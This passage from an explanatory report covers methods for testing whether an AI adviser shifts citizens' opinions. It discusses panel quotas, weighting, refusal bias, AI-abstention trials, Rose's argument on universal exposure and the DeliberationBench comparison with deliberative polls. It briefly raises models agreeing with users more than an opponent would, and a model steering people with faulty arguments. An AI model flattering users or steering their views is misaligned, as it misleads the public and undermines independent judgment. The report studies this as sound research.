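On data from real assemblies, Goldilocks usually kept both the highest and lowest selection probabilities close to the best achievable. It weakens the incentive to lie but can't detect lies, and AI use is harder to check than age. An organiser could ask about AI use among a dozen other habits, without revealing that it affects selection.

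### Correcting the balance afterwards

Organisers who can't fill their quotas can still reweight the answers. A group's weight is its share of the public divided by its share of the panel. The table applies this to 99 non-users drawn at random, using the rates of non-use by age that Gottfried and colleagues reported and approximate figures for the ages of American adults. The levels of support for the proposal are invented.

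| Age | Share of adults | Never use a chatbot | Members on the panel | Weight | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 20% | 34% | 13 | 1.52 | 30% |
| 30–49 | 33% | 39% | 25 | 1.31 | 40% |
| 50–64 | 24% | 58% | 27 | 0.88 | 55% |
| 65 and over | 23% | 77% | 34 | 0.67 | 70% |

If every answer counts equally, 53 per cent of the panel supports the proposal. With the weights, support falls to 48.5 per cent, so the correction turns a majority into a minority.

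Weighting makes the result less precise, because it depends more heavily on a few people. Statisticians express the loss as an effective sample size, the number of equally weighted people who would give the same precision:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights

Here the weights add up to 99 and their squares add up to about 109, so the effective sample size is 99² / 109, or about 90. Correcting for age reduces the panel's precision as much as losing nine members would, a loss most organisers could accept.

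Weighting will reduce the panel's effective size further if young non-users become rare. If the rates of non-use in the four age groups fell to 5, 8, 20 and 50 per cent, from youngest to oldest, a random panel of 99 non-users would have only five members under 30. Each would need a weight of about four, and the panel's effective size would be about 51.

Organisers can correct for age because they know every member's age and the age profile of the public. Outlook is harder to correct for. Suppose 40 per cent of the public distrusts technology companies, and a proposal has the support of 30 per cent of this group and 70 per cent of everyone else. Support among the public is then 54 per cent. If 60 per cent of non-users in every age group are distrustful, support among non-users is 46 per cent. Weighting a panel of non-users by age would not close this 8-point gap, because the panel would still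 be 60 per cent distrustful.

If the organisers had asked about trust, they could have given distrustful members a weight of 0.67 and the others 1.5, giving a result of 54 per cent. They could also have set a quota. In an example from Flanigan and colleagues (2023), 18 per cent of the public is not very concerned about climate change, so organisers of a 100-person climate panel might require 16 to 20 members with that attitude. Either method works only if organisers thought to ask about an attitude and know how common it is among the public.

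Weighting non-users to match the public's level of trust in AI can be a mistake, even if that trust is measured well. If using AI makes people trust it more, some of the public's trust is itself an effect of AI, and the weighting would bring back some of the influence that organisers recruited non-users to avoid.

### Weights and what members hear

Pollsters can reweight their samples with few problems because the people they survey never meet. Panel members do meet, and weighting their votes afterward can't change whose arguments they heard.

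Suppose the panel of 99 non-users splits into tables of eight at random. With 13 members under 30, about 31 per cent of tables would have nobody that age, compared with 15 per cent if the panel had 20, the number needed to match the public's age profile. Even when the young members' votes later count one and a half times, the older members' votes will still reflect discussions that often included no young people. If the proposal were for facial recognition at music festivals, some tables might never hear from anyone who goes to festivals.

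A facilitator can spread the young members across the tables, but 13 of them still have fewer experiences to draw on than 20 would. Weighted voting may also seem unfair to members. A 70-year-old who has given up several weekends could reasonably ask why their vote counts for only two-thirds of one.

Weights are therefore best for the private opinions that organisers collect before members meet and can influence one another. For conclusions reached through discussion, organisers should use quotas to balance the panel, even if that means sending many more invitations.

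### People who won't work without AI

Quotas and weights help only with people who agree to take part. Experiments by METR, which measures what AI systems can do, show how a ban on AI can drive people away. In the first, using data from February to June 2025, experienced open-source programmers took 19 per cent longer over their tasks when they could use AI (uncertainty range 2 to 39 per cent). METR began another experiment that August to see whether newer tools had changed the result. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they came to consider its results unreliable.

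The new experiment described in METR (2026) covered 57 developers, ten of them from the original study, and more than 800 tasks in 143 software projects. Developers listed tasks they intended to do, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. The ten returning developers finished tasks 18 per cent faster with AI, with a range from 38 per cent faster to 9 per cent slower. The new recruits were 4 per cent faster, with a range from 15 per cent faster to 9 per cent slower.

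METR treats its estimates as a likely lower bound on the benefit of AI, because the experiment was missing the people and tasks with the most to gain from it. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30 to 50 per cent said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided listing jobs that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Another never finished any of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Cutting pay from $150 an hour to $50 probably made these problems worse.

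In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the pseudonymous blogger TFD (2026) estimated how much the missing data might matter. TFD calculated an overall speed-up of 6 per cent from METR's data. It was 12 per cent for tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 25 per cent for the developer who gained most. TFD estimated that the overall speed-up would be about 20 per cent if half of the people and tasks were missing and their gains were similar to the largest in the data. TFD chose assumptions that favoured a high figure, so this is not a best guess, but it shows that refusals could hide more of an effect than the experiment measured.

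Organisers of an AI-free panel could lose people in the same way. A daily chatbot user might decline the invitation, or accept it and then skim a long briefing paper that they would normally ask a chatbot to explain. Citizens would probably refuse less often than programmers, because programmers use AI to earn their living, while panel members mostly listen and talk.

### People who won't join a panel run by AI

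The AI-assisted panel loses a different group, the people who are less willing to take part when AI is involved. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, surveyed 1,850 German adults in February 2025. Each person read descriptions of six tasks involved in running an online discussion, such as summarising contributions or checking facts. Three of the tasks were randomly attributed to human moderators and three to AI, and people rated how interested they would be in taking part. For tasks done by people, 47.4 per cent of answers were on the willing side of the scale, compared with 40.0 per cent for tasks done by AI. Respondents also expected AI to make the discussions worse.

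Of the 761 people who had shown no interest in at least one of the AI versions, 45 per cent gave distrust or fear of AI as a reason and 13 per cent said they preferred dealing with people. People who saw greater risks in AI were more reluctant, while those who saw benefits or used it more were less so. General attitudes to technology made no difference, and education and income did not affect interest in taking part. Quotas for education would therefore do little to get reluctant people to take part.

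The survey measured interest in a hypothetical event, and people who try AI-run deliberation may like it better. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch note that participants in an earlier experiment sometimes preferred AI's work to a human mediator's. But people who receive an invitation will usually decide without that experience, much like the survey respondents.

If organisers tell people which panel they would join before asking them to commit, both kinds of refusal can create a gap between the panels that the adviser did not cause. The figures in this table are invented.

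| Volunteers | Share of all volunteers | Support for the proposal | Join the AI-free panel | Join the assisted panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse an AI-run panel | 15% | 30% | Yes | No |
| Refuse to go without AI | 10% | 70% | No | Yes |
| Accept either | 75% | 55% | Yes | Yes |

Support would be about 51 per cent on the AI-free panel and 57 per cent on the assisted one before the adviser did anything. Refusals widen the gap because the AI-free panel loses supporters of the proposal and the assisted panel loses opponents. If the adviser then moved its panel 6 points against the proposal, the two panels would finish level, and comparing them would not reveal the adviser's influence.

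### Assigning only people who accept either panel

Organisers can avoid this by describing both panels in the invitation, accepting only people who agree to join either, and then assigning them to a panel by lot. In the invented example, support would start at 55 per cent on both panels.

If a quarter of volunteers refused a panel, organisers would need to recruit a third more to replace them. They would also measure the adviser's effect only on people who don't mind which panel they join. If the adviser moved these people by 10 points, and could have moved the missing quarter by anything from 0 to 20, the effect on all volunteers would lie between 7.5 and 12.5 points. Organisers can reduce this uncertainty a little by asking everyone who responds, including those who refuse a panel, for their opinion on the question. If the refusers have much the same opinions as the rest, there is less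 reason to expect that the adviser would affect them differently.

A recent trial shows how much eligibility conditions can shrink a pool of candidates. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, screened 7,900 American ChatGPT users. To qualify, people had to use ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, use the Chrome browser and be willing to give up AI assistants for $40 a week. Only 1,250 met all the conditions, and 625 entered the trial. The researchers randomly assigned them to go without AI for two weeks or one day, and blocked 36 AI services in their browsers.

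Even among these willing people, the groups did not stay alike, because 86 per cent of the two-week group completed the final survey, compared with 74 per cent of the one-day group. Payment may be one reason, since the two-week group could earn an $80 bonus for abstaining and the one-day group less than $6. Of the two-week participants who finished, 81 per cent had avoided AI throughout. An organiser should therefore pay both panels the same and count everyone in the panel they were assigned to.

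Members who leave also upset the quotas. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) reports that, across 25 assemblies, some groups dropped out at higher rates than others. According to *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025), organisers usually learn about drop-outs too late to recruit anyone new, so they choose alternates in advance or start with a larger panel. For an AI-free panel, the alternates should include plenty of daily chatbot users, since they seem the most likely to leave.

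METR has since tried a design in which nobody has to work without AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants all worked on the same problem with one of two Claude models, assigned at random. Those with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older one achieved in eight. Organisers could similarly compare two AI advisers without losing people who insist on having AI. But they would still lose people who distrust AI, and the comparison would only show which adviser has more influence.

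### Three ways to fill the panel

Organisers can recruit only people who don't use AI, recruit a cross-section of the public and ask them not to use it, or set quotas for different levels of use.

| Panel | What it does well | Main weakness | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-users only | Excludes most earlier direct use | Older and more distrustful than the public | How does the adviser affect people who are new to AI? |
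| Cross-section, abstaining | Resembles the public | Members bring earlier AI influence with them | What does the adviser add to ordinary life? |
| Mixed by degree of use | Shows differences between light and heavy users | Needs far more people | Does the adviser affect habitual users differently? |

If organisers want to test a panel of non-users against one with an AI adviser, they should recruit non-users for both panels and draw lots to decide who gets the adviser. If they drew the assisted panel from the whole public, the two groups would differ in more than AI use. Some non-users would refuse, since people who had used AI less were a little more reluctant in Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's survey. The result would also apply to fewer people each year as more of the public takes up chatbots.

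A government deciding whether to buy an adviser should choose the cross-section, because its members are the kind of people who would serve on a real assembly. Organisers should ask them not to use AI for the panel's question, but let them use it for anything else. A programmer could then keep using AI at work, and fewer heavy users would have a reason to refuse to take part.

A complete ban could also change members' social lives. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, people who gave up AI for two weeks felt less lonely and saw more people in person than the one-day group. Asked how their social lives had changed, about 8 per cent said they had turned to other people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI. A panel member who did this might ask a friend about the panel's question, and the friend could repeat something a chatbot had told them.

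The mixed panel might have quotas for people who never use chatbots, use them occasionally and use them daily. If earlier chatbot use has already had part of the adviser's effect on daily users, the adviser should move them less than non-users. Testing this means detecting a difference in effect between two equal groups, which takes about four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of the same size. The 385 members per condition needed to detect a 10-point overall effect would become about 1,540 for a 10-point difference, even if members formed their opinions separately.

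Light and heavy users also influence each other once they start talking, so organisers would have to compare the two groups' opinions before the first discussion or vary the share of heavy users from panel to panel, much as in the experiment with deliberately exposed members. But while organisers can use a lottery to choose who talks to a chatbot for half an hour, they can't use one to choose who has used a chatbot every day for three years. If panels with more heavy users reached different conclusions, the cause might be their members' jobs, age or schooling rather than their AI use.

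## What can be compared when nobody is unexposed

However carefully organisers choose and isolate a panel, its members come from a society that uses AI. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose explained in the 1980s that researchers can't find the effect of an exposure by comparing people who have all been exposed to the same degree.

### Rose's argument

Rose (1985), in *Sick individuals and sick populations*, imagined a country where everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day. Researchers who compared lung cancer patients with healthy people there would find that the two groups differed in inherited susceptibility but not in smoking, and would conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease.

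Rose also gave the real example of heart disease in Scottish towns, where death rates had no visible relation to how soft the drinking water was, because all Scottish water is soft. Across the UK, where softness varies more, these deaths were clearly more common in soft-water towns.

The argument has four steps:

1. Researchers can detect a cause by comparing people only if some people have had more of it than others.
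2. In this population, everyone has had the same amount.
3. Differences between people must therefore come from something else, such as how susceptible they are.
4. So the comparison can't reveal the cause, even if it is responsible for almost every case.

Suppose AI had moved everyone 10 points towards supporting facial recognition. Supporters and opponents would still differ in age, politics and whether they had ever been burgled, but not in their exposure to AI. A researcher who correctly found that AI explains none of the disagreement between citizens could wrongly infer that it had no effect on public opinion.

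The second step is false today, since the exposure index was about 7.5 per cent for Ruth and 40 per cent for Daniel. Ruth's figure is still above zero, so comparing her with Daniel can show only the effect of his extra exposure. To get around this, researchers can study differences in the amount of exposure or use opinions that people recorded before AI was common.

### Extrapolating to zero

Suppose researchers find that 52 per cent of people with an index of 10 per cent support a proposal, against 58 per cent of people with an index of 40 per cent. They want to estimate support at an index of zero, but they have nobody at that level to ask, so their estimate depends on the shape of the curve they assume. These figures are invented.

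| Assumed effect of exposure | Support at 0% | At 10% | At 20% | At 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every percentage point has the same effect | 50% | 52% | 54% | 58% |
| Early exposure matters most (square root) | 46% | 52% | 54.5% | 58% |
| The first 10 points have no effect | 52% | 52% | 54% | 58% |

For a person with an index of 20 per cent, AI has raised support by 4 points under the first assumption, 8.5 under the second and 2 under the third. More data would hardly help. Researchers would need about 80,000 people in the 20 per cent group alone to detect the half-point difference between the first two curves there, and the first and third curves are identical at every index value that anyone has.

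The extrapolation is safer if some people have close to zero exposure. *Difference-in-Differences Estimators When No Unit Remains Untreated* (de Chaisemartin, Ciccia and colleagues, 2024) shows that researchers can use nearly untreated people as the control group, provided that everyone was untreated at some earlier date and opinions would otherwise have changed in parallel. Someone who read only a large national newspaper would have an index of about 2 per cent, but such people are probably unusual in other ways too.

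Researchers must also measure each person's total exposure. *The riddle of shiftwork and disturbed chronobiology* (Erren, Lewis and Morfeld, 2020) reworks data from a 1950 study of smoking and lung cancer. In the reworked data, men who smoked more than 20 cigarettes a day had 2.25 times the odds of lung cancer of men who smoked less. If the study had counted only cigarettes smoked at work, and everyone had smoked half of theirs there, the ratio would have risen slightly, to 2.44. If three-quarters of the patients had smoked only 40 per cent of theirs at work, perhaps because they already felt ill, it would have fallen to 0.59, making heavy smoking look protective.

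The shares of smoking done at work were invented, and the last estimate is imprecise, but the warning applies to surveys that count only chatbot use. If people heavily influenced by AI encounter it mostly through the news, such a survey could even get the direction of the effect wrong.

### Places that took up AI at different times

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by comparing changes over time. Local newspapers differ greatly in how much AI text they publish. Suppose one town's paper adopts AI in 2024 and a similar town's paper does not. By 2026, support for a proposal has risen from 50 to 57 per cent in the first town and from 48 to 51 per cent in the second, so the first rise is 4 points larger. Researchers using a method called difference-in-differences would attribute those 4 points to the first paper's use of AI, assuming that support would otherwise have changed by the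 same amount in both towns.

The method works only while some places have yet to adopt AI. Once all of them have, comparing groups can't recover later effects, according to *Treatment Effects in Staggered Adoption Designs with Non-Parallel Trends* (2023). Residents of the second town already use chatbots and read AI search summaries in 2026, so the 4 points measure one newspaper's contribution, not that of AI as a whole.

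Exposure to AI may vary more between countries than between towns, but countries also differ in their politics, schools and media. Marmot, in *Economic and social determinants of disease*, writes that epidemiologists are wary of comparing whole populations, because the people who fall ill in a country with many smokers may not be the smokers. Similarly, in a country where AI use is high, opinion might have changed most among people who rarely use it.

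### Asking people to stop

Researchers can also assign differences in exposure at random, so that age and outlook no longer explain the result. Zhao and colleagues based their AI abstention trial on earlier experiments in which people deactivated Facebook or Instagram. They had the control group abstain for a day instead of carrying on as usual, partly to reduce dropout. The fall in loneliness outlasted the ban, with a gap between the groups of 0.10 standard deviations during the trial and 0.16 two weeks after participants could use AI again.

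Zhao and colleagues expect such trials to become more important as researchers run out of non-users to introduce to AI. But their trial measured well-being, social life and work, not political or moral opinions. The University of Calgary's *How AI Chatbots Affect Cognition, Behavior, and Physiology across Access/Abstinence Phases* describes a study closer to a panel's work, with thinking tasks before, during and after a period when the researchers block participants' access to AI.

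Organisers could also borrow from trials that restrict phone use. The publication Every reports one in which 619 Germans gave up their smartphones for a week, used them for an hour less each day, or carried on as usual. A similar trial could measure the effect of different amounts of AI use without relying on people's own choices. But four months later, the first group was using phones 38 minutes less a day and the second 45 minutes less, so the difference between them had largely disappeared. Keeping people to an assigned amount is also hard. In another trial, which blocked the internet on people's phones, only a quarter of participants met the researchers' definition of success, according to Georgetown University.

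Giving up chatbots and AI summaries would not bring anyone's exposure to zero. If Daniel spent his 15 minutes of AI summaries on commercial websites instead, his index would fall from 40 to about 23 per cent. People who stop using AI may also still be affected by their earlier use, unlike people who never started.

### DeliberationBench

The other way to get around Rose's argument is to look for people who deliberated before AI was common. Hewitt and colleagues did this in DeliberationBench, their experiment with models from six companies, by using records of deliberative polls. The political scientist James Fishkin developed these polls at Stanford in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts, then survey them again.

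The researchers took 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. The subjects included a wealth tax, ranked-choice voting, nuclear power and how human-like chatbots should be. For each proposal, they compared the average opinion change in the original poll with the average change among new participants who discussed the subject with an AI model.

The new participants' ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points, up or down, on a 0-to-10 scale for the proposals on American policy, and by 1.30 points for those on chatbots. The average changes tended to go the same way as in the polls. If there were no real relationship, a match at least this strong would occur by chance about 2 per cent of the time for the policy proposals and 1 per cent for the chatbot proposals. The control group, which discussed travel, showed no such pattern.

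In the polls on American policy, members' opinions moved closer together and the gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points. By contrast, after conversations with AI that gap stayed about the same and the overall spread of opinion widened slightly, though not clearly more than in the control group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have agreed with users more than a political opponent would, but they did not test this.

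The result is mildly reassuring about steering, because the models generally moved people in the same direction as human discussion had. But the models could match human discussion across dozens of proposals and still steer people on any one of them. Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt accept in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* that a model could move people in the right direction with faulty arguments. They also have to assume that another random sample would have changed its mind in much the same way as the original.

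The records are also less free of AI than they look. Of the 65 proposals, 36 come from a 2023 forum on chatbots that Meta commissioned, held after ChatGPT became available in November 2022. The other 29 come from polls in 2019, 2021 and 2022. Kroner Dale and colleagues say the benchmark will need a continual supply of new polls, but the people in those polls will have used AI. Over time, the researchers would be comparing AI's influence with discussions that AI had already influenced.

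### When an old panel can serve as a control

Medical researchers call people from an earlier study historical controls when they use them as a comparison group. In 1976 the statistician Stuart Pocock proposed six conditions for using such controls, which Harton, Segal and colleagues (2021) quote in *Combining Real-World and Randomized Control Trial Data Using Data-Adaptive Weighting*. The table applies these conditions to a deliberative poll from 2019.

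| Pocock's condition, in brief | Could a 2019 poll meet it? |
|---|---|
| The old controls had the same standard treatment as the new ones | Yes, if organisers reuse the format and briefing |
| They come from a recent study with the same entry rules | Same rules, but not recent |
| Researchers measured the outcome in the same way | Yes, with identical questions |
| The two groups have similar characteristics | Roughly, with quotas or weights |
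| The same organisation ran both studies, with largely the same staff | Sometimes |
| There is no other reason to expect different results | No |

It is hard to avoid both failures, because a record has to be old to be free of AI but recent to be comparable. Since 2019 the public has lived through a pandemic, several elections and a sharp rise in prices. If support for a proposal is 10 points higher on a new panel, any of these might be the cause. *Management of trials in the development of cancer chemotherapy*, a paper from 1978, warns that researchers who use old records as controls come close to assuming they already understand everything that affects the result.

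Organisers can check how quickly opinion was already moving. If support rose by 4 points between polls in 2015 and 2019, the same rate would add another 7 points by 2026. A much larger rise would be harder to explain without some new influence, though that influence need not be AI.

Statisticians have more elaborate methods, but these can backfire here. *Summarising salient information on historical controls* (Hatswell, Freemantle and colleagues, 2020) describes "dynamic borrowing", which gives old controls less weight the more their results differ from those of current controls. This makes sense in a drug trial, where a difference suggests that the old data are unsuitable. But if AI has shifted the whole public's views, the difference between the old panel and today's AI-free panel is what organisers are looking for, and dynamic borrowing would give the old panel less weight because of it.

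Old records also don't cover new questions. Hewitt and colleagues left out many proposals, including ones on immigration, because the relevant facts had changed since the polls. The Irish assembly voted on abortion before ChatGPT existed, but Irish voters then changed the constitution, so an assembly today would face a different question. A bypass announced last week has no earlier deliberation to compare with. The questions on which people would most like an independent view, such as how much power to give AI, are often too new to have a useful record.

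### Settling for ordinary exposure

When there is no suitable record and nobody has close to zero exposure, organisers can still test what the adviser adds to ordinary exposure. That is enough for a government deciding whether to buy an adviser.

A society that ran only this test could not detect a shift that everyone shared. Rose compared the blood pressure of Kenyan nomads and London civil servants. A doctor could learn why one civil servant had higher blood pressure than another and still not know why high blood pressure was common in London and absent among the nomads. Similarly, researchers could learn year after year which citizens an adviser sways most without discovering that AI had shifted all their views before the test began.

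Rose also pointed out that doctors base their idea of normal on what is common locally. If the popular AI systems lean the same way on a question and the public has absorbed that lean, people will see it as the middle ground, and an adviser that shares it will seem neutral.

Organisers can reduce this loss by putting the same few questions to a new AI-free panel every three or four years, with the same format and wording. In 2036 the results would show how far the considered opinion of ordinary citizens had moved since 2026, but not how much of any change AI had caused.
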